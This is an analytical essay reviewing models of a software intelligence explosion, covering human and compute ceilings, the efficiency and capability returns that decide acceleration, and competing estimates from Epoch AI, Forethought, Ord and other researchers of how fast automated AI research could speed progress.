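Their method follows Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI converted tokens into working days in two ways. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would imply 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. An older method, which divides the available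 computing power by a rough estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000.

For a company with 2,000 human researchers, 20 million researcher-equivalents would mean 10,000 per person. The saturation point would then be 99.99% of tasks, and even the low estimate of 2 million would put it at 99.9%. Chips would start to limit research somewhat before that point. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 units of AI labour per person, a laboratory with 90% of its tasks open to AI has a research capacity of 99, just below its human ceiling of 100. At 99%, the human ceiling is 10,000 but capacity is about 5,050, because chips limit research as much as people do.

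A laboratory that reached the compute ceiling with a workforce of this size would have 10,000 times the research output of its staff alone. At λ = 1 and β = 1, A could double about 13 times before growth slowed to the pace the staff alone would have set at the start. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, A could double between six and seven times. Growth would eventually slow in both cases, so neither would count as an explosion by Tadepalli's definition, but both would be extraordinary bursts of progress. The compute ceiling is therefore a strong argument against unlimited acceleration from capability alone, but a much weaker argument against a dangerous or disruptive few years.

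That conclusion relies on the estimate of 20 million, which may be too high because it counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, and most of those chips serve customers. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work, up from less than one before June. If a day of agent running time were worth a day of a researcher's work, saturation would come at 76% of tasks and the ceiling would be only 4.1 times human output. But running time is a poor measure of useful work, and researchers may use few agents because the agents still need supervision, not because chips are scarce. In the six months before OpenAI published these figures in September 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

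The estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models. The last tasks that AI learns may well need the most. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting, for example, runs four agents in parallel. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%, but used more tokens. If expert-level research took 100 times as many tokens per day of work, the 20 million would fall to 200,000, and a company with 2,000 researchers would reach saturation at 99% of tasks. Tadepalli's model leaves this out because it assumes AI is equally efficient at every task it can perform.

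Millions of automated researchers might also be hard to use well. Phil Trammell argues, in work that Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises, that a laboratory's ability to divide, coordinate and recombine their work may limit progress. This would appear as a low λ in the growth equation, so it would reduce the speed-up from a given workforce without changing the ceiling on research output.

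### When a better model does the same tasks better

A new model that can do more tasks usually does the old ones better too, and Tadepalli counts that as efficiency. Few real models therefore improve in "capability alone", which would mean doing new tasks without getting better at any of the old ones.

More capable AI can also improve efficiency directly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level code that runs on the processors, and that this and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20%. The model also improved a smaller companion model that drafts tokens for it to check, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same chips produce about 44% more. In the example, AI labour would rise from 10 to 14.4, the ceiling from 11 to 15.4, and the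 saturation point from 91% to 93.5%.

This is compatible with Tadepalli's argument, since the new skill raises the ceiling only by making each chip more productive. But it means that the two kinds of gain are hard to separate in practice, and that a lab is unlikely to get stuck at a fixed level of efficiency while its models keep taking over new tasks.

A more serious difficulty is that the limit L + X counts AI labour in researcher-equivalents, which requires a rate for converting better work into more work. There may be no such rate, as with Radford and the students. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. Chips would still be rival in that case, but better judgement could raise the limit they impose by an amount that can't be expressed as a number of researchers.

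## The two conditions together and the path they imply

The human ceiling and the compute ceiling both apply, so research capacity can't exceed the lower of the two. The table gives research capacity for nine combinations, again with the human staff as one unit of labour (L = 1) and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

| AI labour, X | 70% of tasks open to AI | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
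| 10 | 7.2 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 55 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 93 | 543 |

From the top left corner, a hundredfold increase in AI labour alone raises capacity from 7.2 to 11, and so does opening 97% of tasks to AI without adding AI labour. Doing both raises it to 543.

Even a gain of that size may not keep progress accelerating, because ideas get harder to find as the technology level, A, rises. The outcome depends on how much A must rise to produce the gain.

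### The required pace of each gain

Tadepalli ties both kinds of gain to the technology level with two constants. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ%. Combining these with the duplication parameter, λ, and idea difficulty, β, gives two returns:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

A software intelligence explosion happens in the model if both returns exceed one, and only then.

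The two returns are the number of times AI labour and the human ceiling each double when a laboratory doubles all the research it has ever done. The growth equation implies that A^β rises in step with cumulative research, after an allowance for duplicated work, so at λ = 1 and β = 1, doubling cumulative research doubles A. If η is 1.2, efficiency then rises 2.3-fold, or 1.2 doublings, so r_E = 1.2. If μ is 0.4, the human-only share falls by 24%, which at σ = 0.5 raises the human ceiling only 1.74-fold, or 0.8 doublings. This laboratory gains enough AI labour for the next doubling of research, but its human ceiling doesn't rise fast enough, so its progress eventually slows.

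The capability condition is easier to meet than it looks because of the factor 1−σ. Each halving of the human-only share raises the ceiling by 1/(1−σ) doublings, which is two at σ = 0.5 and about 2.6 at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. If λ and β are both one and σ is 0.5, each doubling of A has to double efficiency to keep growth steady, but only has to cut the human-only share by 29%. If λ were 0.5 instead, both returns would halve, so both kinds of gain would have to come twice as fast.

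The returns also avoid the problem that A has no natural unit. Replacing A with its square would halve η, μ and β but leave their ratios unchanged. Doublings of A^β are therefore a more meaningful measure than doublings of A.

Research capacity along the table's diagonal rises from 7.2 to 55 to 543, which is close to the threshold. If A rises tenfold at each step and λ and β are both one, research capacity must also rise tenfold to keep the growth rate constant. It rises 7.7-fold and then 9.8-fold, so growth would slow by about a quarter over the first step and hardly at all over the second.

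### Why the smaller return decides

The proof starts from the growth rate of A, which is δR^λ A^(−β). If a 1% rise in A raises research capacity, R, by m%, it raises the growth rate by about (λm − β)%. The growth rate's long-run behaviour therefore depends only on the value m settles at.

Once AI labour far exceeds that of the human staff, the compute ceiling, L + X, rises by η% for each 1% rise in A, while the human ceiling rises by μ/(1−σ)%. R can't keep growing faster than the slower-growing ceiling.

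It doesn't fall far behind the slower one either. When AI can do nearly all tasks and σ is 0.5, the formula for research capacity comes close to

1/R = 1/X + 1/C

where C is the human ceiling. If X and C are both 100, R is 50. If C is 10,000 instead, R is 99. Capacity is always at least half of whichever number is smaller. At σ = 0.61 it is at least a third, and any other σ below one gives some other fixed fraction. Since R stays between a fixed fraction of the lower ceiling and roughly the ceiling itself, it has to grow at the same pace in the long run. So m settles at the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), and

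long-run change in the growth rate per 1% rise in A = β(r* − 1) per cent

where r*, which Tadepalli calls the binding return, is the smaller of r_E and r_C. The result also holds beyond the saturation point, where capacity equals L + X and efficiency sets the pace.

If r* is above one, the growth rate keeps rising. If it is exactly one, the growth rate settles at a positive constant, so A grows exponentially and indefinitely without new chips or staff. If r* is below one, the growth rate falls towards zero, although A still rises without limit. Raising only the higher of the two returns does not change the outcome. If efficiency returns are 1.07, for example, raising capability returns from 2 to 20 would leave the binding return at 1.07.

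A small difference in the binding return can determine whether growth eventually speeds up or slows down, but the effect is hard to detect at first. With β = 1, each doubling of A eventually takes 5% less time than the one before if the binding return is 1.07, and 5% more if it is 0.93. After ten doublings, growth is about 1.6 times as fast as at the start in the first case and 0.6 times as fast in the second. A change in hiring or chip purchases could easily hide this difference.

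### Infinity in finite time

When r* exceeds one, A becomes infinite in finite time, as in the single-index model. Tadepalli's proof of this holds only if better AI starts contributing to research immediately.

Ord calls the time taken by each trip around the feedback loop, from one AI system to an improved successor that does research in turn, the generation time. Ord shows that if this time can't fall below some minimum, even a second, A stays finite, because only finitely many trips fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount to A. For A to reach infinity, generation times have to shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. Ord considers it highly unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero.

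*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it to the same growth equation. A then never becomes infinite, however short the delay. But when r is above one, A grows doubly exponentially, which means that the number of doublings itself grows exponentially.

Growth of this kind technically fails Tadepalli's definition too. Its growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, so each further 1% gain in A raises the growth rate by a smaller percentage than the last, and the definition requires that percentage to stay above some fixed level. Progress would still accelerate without end. A proof that some delay always remains would therefore rule out a software intelligence explosion under that definition without making AI progress noticeably safer or slower.

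### Acceleration that doesn't last

The rule about the smaller return describes where growth ends up. Before then, both margins affect research capacity at once. In the appendix to the paper, Tadepalli derives the response of R to a 1% rise in A as a weighted mix:

w_E η + w_C μ/(1−σ) − a correction

The weights w_E and w_C are the gains in research capacity from 1% more AI labour and 1% more people, respectively, and they add up to one. For the laboratory with ten units of AI labour and half of its tasks open to AI, w_E is 0.09 and w_C is 0.91, so almost all the weight is on capability. The correction accounts for AI labour spreading more thinly as AI takes on new tasks, and it shrinks to zero as the share of tasks open to AI approaches 100%.

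Fast progress on one margin can therefore sustain acceleration for a while if that margin has most of the weight. But the progress itself reduces that weight. As AI takes over more tasks, people become less of a bottleneck, so the weight shifts to AI labour and therefore to efficiency.

Consider a laboratory with 1,000 units of AI labour per unit of human labour and 90% of its tasks open to AI. Suppose that λ and β are one, σ is 0.5, η is 0.8 and μ is 1. Capability returns are then 2, but efficiency returns are only 0.8, so the laboratory fails the test for an explosion. Its path, calculated from the model with these invented values, looks like this:

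| Doublings of A | Human-only share | AI labour | Weight on efficiency | Growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 7% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 1,700 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 5,300 | 54% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 16,000 | 86% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 256,000 | nearly 100% | 2.7 |
| 17 | under 0.0001% | 12 million | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

Progress speeds up almost fivefold before efficiency starts to hold it back, and it returns to its original pace after about 17 doublings, when A has risen about 130,000-fold. People living through the first five doublings would, for most purposes, call this an intelligence explosion, and they couldn't tell otherwise from the growth rate over the first three. Ord similarly argues that, for feedback models in general, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of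 the growth equation.

The two weights are equal where the contributions of AI and human labour to the formula for research capacity are equal:

α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ and rearranging gives

α/(1−α) = (X/L)^(1−σ)

With 1,000 units of AI labour per unit of human labour and σ = 0.61, the right side is about 14.8, so the weights are equal when AI can do about 94% of tasks. Capability gains affect research capacity more than efficiency gains do below this share, and less above it. The share rises to about 97% with 10,000 units of AI labour per unit of human labour, and falls to 71% with ten.

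Tadepalli's claim that "neither margin can substitute for the other" is therefore about sustained acceleration. For a limited period, fast progress on one margin can make up for slow progress on the other, and that period can be long enough to matter more than what follows.

### Passing the threshold slowly

A laboratory can also meet both conditions and still speed up very slowly. Tadepalli's central estimate of the binding return is 1.07, with efficiency as the slower margin. At that value, each doubling of A^β eventually raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.07, or about 5%, so a tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 47 doublings.

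That count needs no separate assumption about λ, because the binding return already includes λ, but converting the count into efficiency gains does need one. Each doubling of A^β brings 1.07/λ doublings of efficiency, so the more research effort is wasted on duplication, the further efficiency has to rise before progress is ten times as fast.

Chan and colleagues work through a case with r = 1.39, in which the same speed-up takes only about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table compares their result with less favourable cases. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

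| Binding return | λ | Doublings of efficiency | Orders of magnitude | Time to a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 1 | 12 | 3.6 | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 0.6 | 20 | 6 | 3 years |
| 1.07 | 1 | 51 | 15 | 7.6 years |
| 1.07 | 0.6 | 85 | 25 | 12.6 years |

Only the top row comes from Chan and colleagues. The other rows apply the same equation with λ at one, the highest value Tadepalli allows, and at 0.6. They assume that efficiency is already the only constraint and that its first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the top row. If the first doubling took nine months, all the times in the table would double.

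The rows with λ at 1 and 0.6 keep the return fixed at 1.39 and let β adjust, because historical growth rates constrain the ratio λ/β more tightly than either parameter alone. Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01 with λ capped at 1 would give a return of 0.99, and there would be no explosion.

Acceleration is also hard to detect when the binding return is only slightly above one. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees each improvement arrive and knows the original pace, and they calculate how many improvements this observer would need to tell acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement raises A by 10% and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 29 improvements when the growth rate rises as quickly as in Chan and colleagues' case. With a binding return of 1.07 and β = 1, it gives about 90, by which time A would have risen roughly 5,000-fold.

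Li and colleagues also show that the average waiting time until A becomes infinite can be infinite, even in a model where an explosion is certain. This happens if the return could be arbitrarily close to one, because the cases just above that threshold take so long that they dominate the average. An expected date would then be meaningless, although a median date could still exist.

### How much room software has to improve

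Real software can't improve forever on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below one as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are. Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond that of the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

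The estimate uses human learning as its benchmark. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28 operations, AI would need to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning, and Forethought widens this to between two and six. It adds another four to ten for improvements on human learning, since people see far less data than would be ideal for a brain of their size, spend most of their time on matters irrelevant to research, and have to coordinate through slow and imperfect language. The individual guesses for these improvements added up to as many as 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought cut to ten partly because some gains might overlap.

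These numbers are very rough. If 10^26 operations were enough to train such a system, the central estimate of the gap to human learning would shrink by two orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12, but it adds little independent support because it reuses the same estimate of four to ten for improvements on human learning. It also warns that progress could slow long before any physical limit. The largest historical gain Forethought cites is a two-order-of-magnitude improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a system as good as GPT-2.

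Even so, the range is narrow enough to matter if the binding return is 1.07. At λ = 1, a tenfold speed-up then requires efficiency to rise by 15 orders of magnitude, close to the top of the range, and at λ = 0.6 it requires 25, well beyond it. This comparison is probably too generous, because the range is for training efficiency. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models only two to four times as cheap to run, so 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in training might mean as few as 3 to 8 in the efficiency that determines the number of automated researchers. With a return of 1.39, a tenfold speed-up at λ = 1 requires only 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is within most of even that lower range.

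Returns may also decline along the way. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. A laboratory that started with r at 1.07 would then drop below one after covering 7% of the distance to the limit. If the limit were 11 orders of magnitude away and λ were one, efficiency would have risen about fivefold by that point, and progress would have peaked at about 6% above its starting pace. Forethought acknowledges that returns might instead hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit, in which case the same laboratory would reach about 4.5 times its starting pace. Both figures combine Tadepalli's estimate with Forethought's assumptions, and they differ so much that the starting value of r is a poor guide to the eventual speed.

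Much of the speed in Forethought's own forecast comes from an initial jump rather than sustained acceleration. Forethought assumes that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of eight. After that, with the median values of its parameters, each doubling of software initially speeds up progress by only about 3.5%. Forethought still thinks there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grows. Each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

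## Models in which one kind of gain can make up for the other

In Tadepalli's model, the slower gain determines the outcome because the model assumes that research tasks are complements and that people always do some of them. Models that drop either assumption, or that let the stock of chips grow, can give a different answer from the same data.

### One number for all software progress

In the single-index model, progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, whatever kind of improvement raises A. Chan and colleagues justify this with two extreme cases, both assuming that AI already does all AI research. In the pure efficiency case, every improvement reduces the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability, so the same chips run more copies. In the pure capability case, every improvement reduces the compute needed for training, and the developer uses the saved compute to train a more capable model.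 Chan and colleagues assume that this increase in capability is worth a proportional number of extra copies.

AI labour is then proportional to A in both cases. A laboratory could make up for a lack of efficiency gains by training better models, or for a lack of capability gains by running more copies.

This seems to contradict Tadepalli, but much of the conflict comes from the word "capability". Once AI does every task, a more capable model can only do those tasks better, which Tadepalli counts as efficiency. Both of Chan and colleagues' cases therefore describe efficiency gains in Tadepalli's sense. Their model has no human ceiling because it starts when AI already does every task.

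It remains uncertain how many more researchers would be needed to match a given improvement in their quality. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth θ doublings of the workforce, the condition for acceleration becomes θλ > β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 1, θ must exceed 1.67, so Chan and colleagues' assumption that θ is 1 would rule out an explosion in the capability case.

Cunningham and colleagues collect two estimates that bear on θ, one of how much a capability score rises with training compute and one of how much extra run-time compute can substitute for a higher score. Multiplying them gives a θ of roughly 1 to 2, which includes the threshold of 1.67. This range is only a rough guide, because the second estimate combines two older studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and because the calculation treats better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute.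 Still, it gives some support to Chan and colleagues' suspicion that a proportional workforce undervalues capability gains.

### Two feedback loops that add up

An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper splits A into training efficiency and inference efficiency. Higher training efficiency produces better models from the same training compute, and higher inference efficiency produces more AI labour from the same inference compute. Better models and more AI labour speed up research into both kinds of efficiency, so each kind helps the other grow.

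Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a sum:

core loop + inference loop > 1

In the core loop, gains in training efficiency lead to better models, which then contribute to training research. The inference loop is longer because better models first improve inference efficiency, which provides extra AI labour to speed up training research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% rise in either model quality or AI labour speeds up both kinds of research by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in training efficiency improves model quality by 0.8%. If training efficiency rises by 1%, training research must speed up by 1% to keep the growth rate from falling. The resulting 0.8% gain in model quality speeds it up by 0.4%, which is the core loop's contribution.

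The better models also speed up inference research by 0.4%. Gains in inference efficiency partly sustain themselves. Suppose each 1% gain speeds up further gains by 0.7%, 0.5% from the extra AI labour and 0.2% from building on earlier discoveries. Each 1% gain then falls 0.3% short of sustaining itself, so the 0.4% speed-up from better models supports a 1.33% rise in inference efficiency (0.4/0.3). That provides 1.33% more AI labour, which speeds up training research by 0.67%.

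In this model, strength in one loop compensates for weakness in the other. Training research alone supplies 0.4% of the 1% it needs to accelerate, and inference research alone supplies 0.7%, but the two loops add up to 1.07, which is just enough.

### Why the sum can change

Cunningham and colleagues call their condition local because it uses the elasticities at one moment. In Tadepalli's model too, the effect on research capacity at any one moment is a weighted sum of the two kinds of gain. The models differ in what happens to the weights afterwards.

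In the example, model quality and AI labour have equal weight. Suppose they combine like tasks in Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5, and that past discoveries in training neither help nor hinder new ones. Each doubling of cumulative research then produces 0.8 doublings of model quality and 1.25 doublings of AI labour. Because AI labour grows faster than model quality, extra labour helps less and less.

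| Doublings of cumulative research | Weight on AI labour | Core loop | Inference loop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The sum falls below one before cumulative research has doubled, and it eventually settles at 0.8, the return on the slower gain. If σ were exactly one, the weights would stay at 50% and the sum at 1.07, so progress would keep accelerating. If σ were above one, the weight would shift towards the faster gain and the acceleration would strengthen. The additive test and the two-condition test therefore agree about the present, and their predictions for the future differ only if quality and quantity are easy enough to substitute for each other.

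Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect AI to produce "growth spurts" for a similar reason. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each accounting for half the total cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Some processes also have low natural limits on how much they can improve. For example, low-level code that runs a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

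They also think the inference loop is weak at present, because agents plateaued so early in the NanoGPT tests. If more AI labour stopped helping training research altogether, only the core loop would remain, and inference efficiency could accelerate without training efficiency also accelerating. One optimisation contest is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the early plateau fits a σ below one better than a σ above one.

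### When no human tasks are left

In Tadepalli's model, AI never quite takes over every task. If it did, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

Full automation can make up for slow progress in capability, because AI then has no tasks left to learn, but it can't make up for slow progress in efficiency. A laboratory with efficiency returns of 1.2 and capability returns of 0.8 eventually slows down as long as people keep some of the tasks, because the limit that human work puts on its progress rises too slowly. If AI learned all the remaining tasks at once, the same laboratory would start to accelerate. A laboratory with efficiency returns of 0.8 would slow down either way.

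Over a limited period, nearly full automation may be almost as good as full automation. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 units of AI labour per person and AI can do 99.9% of tasks. At σ = 0.5, its research capacity is about 9,900 times what the people would produce alone, compared with 10,001 times under full automation. At σ = 0, the remaining 0.1% of tasks would limit it to 1,000 times. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model does not suit a world in which AI does all the research, and notes that some experts expect something close to that within a few years.

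Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in these models, the usual test for a software intelligence explosion is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. The test applies evidence about human researchers to AI ones, which is valid only if millions of AI researchers working in parallel would add to progress at the same rate as the much smaller human workforces in the data.

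### A labour explosion

Ord argues that these models describe a "labour explosion", because in them the amount of work that AI does at a fixed level of ability grows without limit. The literature still lacks a model of AI that becomes steadily more intelligent.

One obstacle is that intelligence has no natural unit. Researchers can count how many copies of a system fit on a chip, but they might disagree about how much more intelligent one system is than another, even if they agree on which is more intelligent. Ord gives the example of Elo chess ratings, which are logarithmic. A program that gains the same number of points every year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both scales are valid, but they give different values for how quickly progress gets harder.

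The choice of scale affects some conclusions more than others. Growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and slower on another. Whether a quantity becomes infinite in finite time depends less on the scale, because if a number becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. The answer can still differ between measures that cover different abilities, since AI could make unlimited progress on a narrow measure while a broader one stays finite.

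Ord applies this to effective compute. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Where answers can't be scored cleanly, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. An efficiency explosion could then reach its limit without producing a system that outperforms people at everything.

Extra efficiency might not enable AI to do the last research tasks, as the premise of full automation requires. However, AI research is relatively favourable for AI to learn. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can test a change quickly, observe the result and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Choosing a research programme that will produce useful results in two years gives much slower feedback.

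Ord also sketches how an explosion might unfold if the feedback loop can't become arbitrarily short. Human researchers first produce exponential progress at today's pace. As AI takes over, each trip around the loop gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. If each trip brings the same proportional gain, growth accelerates only during the change from human to machine speed. Tadepalli's definition would exclude this path, even though the pace could increase enormously.

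### Research judgement better than any person's

Some forecasts depend on AI becoming better than people at research, not just more plentiful. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers progress from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a second phase of that model, in which progress accelerates further because AI has superhuman "research taste", or judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

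METR's model doesn't separate taste from software engineering, so METR uses it only to predict when automation will arrive, not how fast progress will be afterwards. METR criticises the AI Futures Project's model for being too sensitive to whether growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is speeding up. Changing that assumption can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This makes it very uncertain when the taste phase would start, but doesn't count as evidence against there being one.

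Tadepalli counts superhuman taste as efficiency, which requires a rate at which adequate work can substitute for excellent work. In some cases this is reasonable. Suppose an expert's idea for speeding up training works 20% of the time and a mediocre AI's idea works 1% of the time. About 22 independent ideas from the AI give the same chance of at least one success. If each AI idea costs less than 1/22 as much as the expert's and testing is free, the AI provides that chance at a lower total cost.

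Generating more ideas becomes a poorer substitute for better judgement as the required quality rises. Suppose the quality of an AI's ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The table shows how many ideas the AI needs, on average, to get one that meets a given standard, and how much it would gain from an improvement in judgement that raised the quality of every idea by one standard deviation.

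| Bar, in standard deviations above the AI's average idea | Ideas needed | Ideas needed with better judgement | Gain from better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,000 | 740 | 43-fold |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 32,000 | 110-fold |
| 6 | 1 billion | 3.5 million | 290-fold |

The same improvement in judgement is worth as much as having 43 times as many copies at the lowest bar and 290 times as many at the highest. An efficiency index based on routine work would therefore badly undervalue better judgement on the hardest problems.

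Under a different distribution, however, quality and quantity would trade off at a constant rate, as Tadepalli assumes. If ideas twice as good are always eight times as rare, then judgement that makes every idea twice as good is always worth eight times as many copies. Nobody knows which distribution describes ideas in AI research.

Both calculations also assume that the laboratory can recognise the best of the ideas it generates. If this takes good judgement, a billion ideas from a model with poor judgement are of little use. If it takes experiments instead, testing the ideas may require far more resources than generating them. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so a hundred copies may provide far fewer than a hundred independent ideas.

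AI judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can, in some situations, predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Individual decisions are easier to compare than choices of a whole research direction, however. Cunningham and colleagues still consider it plausible that AI will remain weaker at taste and vision while it gets very good at optimising measurable targets.

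If superhuman taste arrives, it could satisfy the efficiency condition even while the cost of running AI falls slowly, because each unit of compute would produce much more valuable research. The usual evidence on efficiency, the falling price of a fixed level of performance, would largely not reflect this gain. The possibility therefore casts more doubt on Tadepalli's measurement of efficiency than on the claim that an explosion needs efficiency gains. If only people could do some essential task, better taste still wouldn't remove the human ceiling.

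### Letting chips join the loop

A software intelligence explosion excludes growth in chips by definition, but a broader feedback loop can include it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more automated software researchers. Besides this technological loop, there is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

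A simplified two-sector version shows why chips can help. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.3 doublings of the chip stock's computing power. Software alone falls short of the one doubling it needs to sustain itself. But AI labour is the product of software efficiency and computing power, so it rises by 1.1 doublings, and progress accelerates.

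Here, doubling the number of chips has the same effect on the amount of AI labour as doubling efficiency, so faster growth in chips can permanently make up for slow growth in efficiency. In Tadepalli's terms, the hardware loop relaxes the efficiency condition but leaves the capability condition in place. Davidson and colleagues reach a compatible result. In their model, bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent explosive growth, as long as automation of those tasks advances fast enough.

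In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the step the capability condition is about. Davidson and colleagues also describe the simulation as simple, so it is better evidence that linked loops can be powerful than that they would lead to a singularity within six years.

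Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Overall acceleration is more likely than acceleration from any single loop, because progress can draw on all three. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a failure of the software loop would often delay acceleration rather than prevent it.

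The delay could be long. Ord notes that one cycle of a feedback loop can take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for training methods, and decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology.

The wider economic loop also looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies can still buy chips well before most firms become more productive, because investors finance much of their spending in anticipation of later revenue, but this makes the loop depend on investors' confidence.

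## Experiments, training runs and other claims on the same compute

Tadepalli's model has a fixed stock of compute, which includes only the chips that run automated researchers. A real laboratory also needs chips to test those researchers' ideas and train the resulting models. Suppose it has 1,000 chips, with 400 running AI researchers, 500 running experiments and 100 training the next model. If efficiency rises tenfold, the 400 chips can run ten times as many researchers, but each researcher gets only a tenth as much compute for experiments.

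The shortage matters little if researchers can replace experiments with more careful thought. If every advance needs some testing, however, the number of useful experiments puts a third ceiling on research. Tadepalli's reasoning about the human and compute ceilings carries over to it. If a 1% rise in the technology level, A, lets the same chips run ε% more useful experiments, an explosion also requires

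experiment returns = λε/β > 1

and the smallest of the three returns decides the long-run outcome.

### Two opposite estimates

Whether this third condition applies depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, written here as σ_K to distinguish it from σ, the elasticity between research tasks. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse three cases in which AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ_K is above one, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as in the single-index model. If σ_K is exactly one, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of research, so the test is harder to pass. If σ_K is below one and the number of experiments is fixed, an explosion requires a negative β, which would mean that human researchers alone already produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this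 fairly implausible.

They estimated σ_K from the choices of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each company and year, they put together figures for headcount, pay, the rental price of computing power and the compute used for research. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible shifts towards whichever input gets cheaper, and the strength of the shift reveals σ_K:

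ln(research compute per employee) = σ_K × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster than its relative price fell. The estimate of σ_K was 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute for each other.

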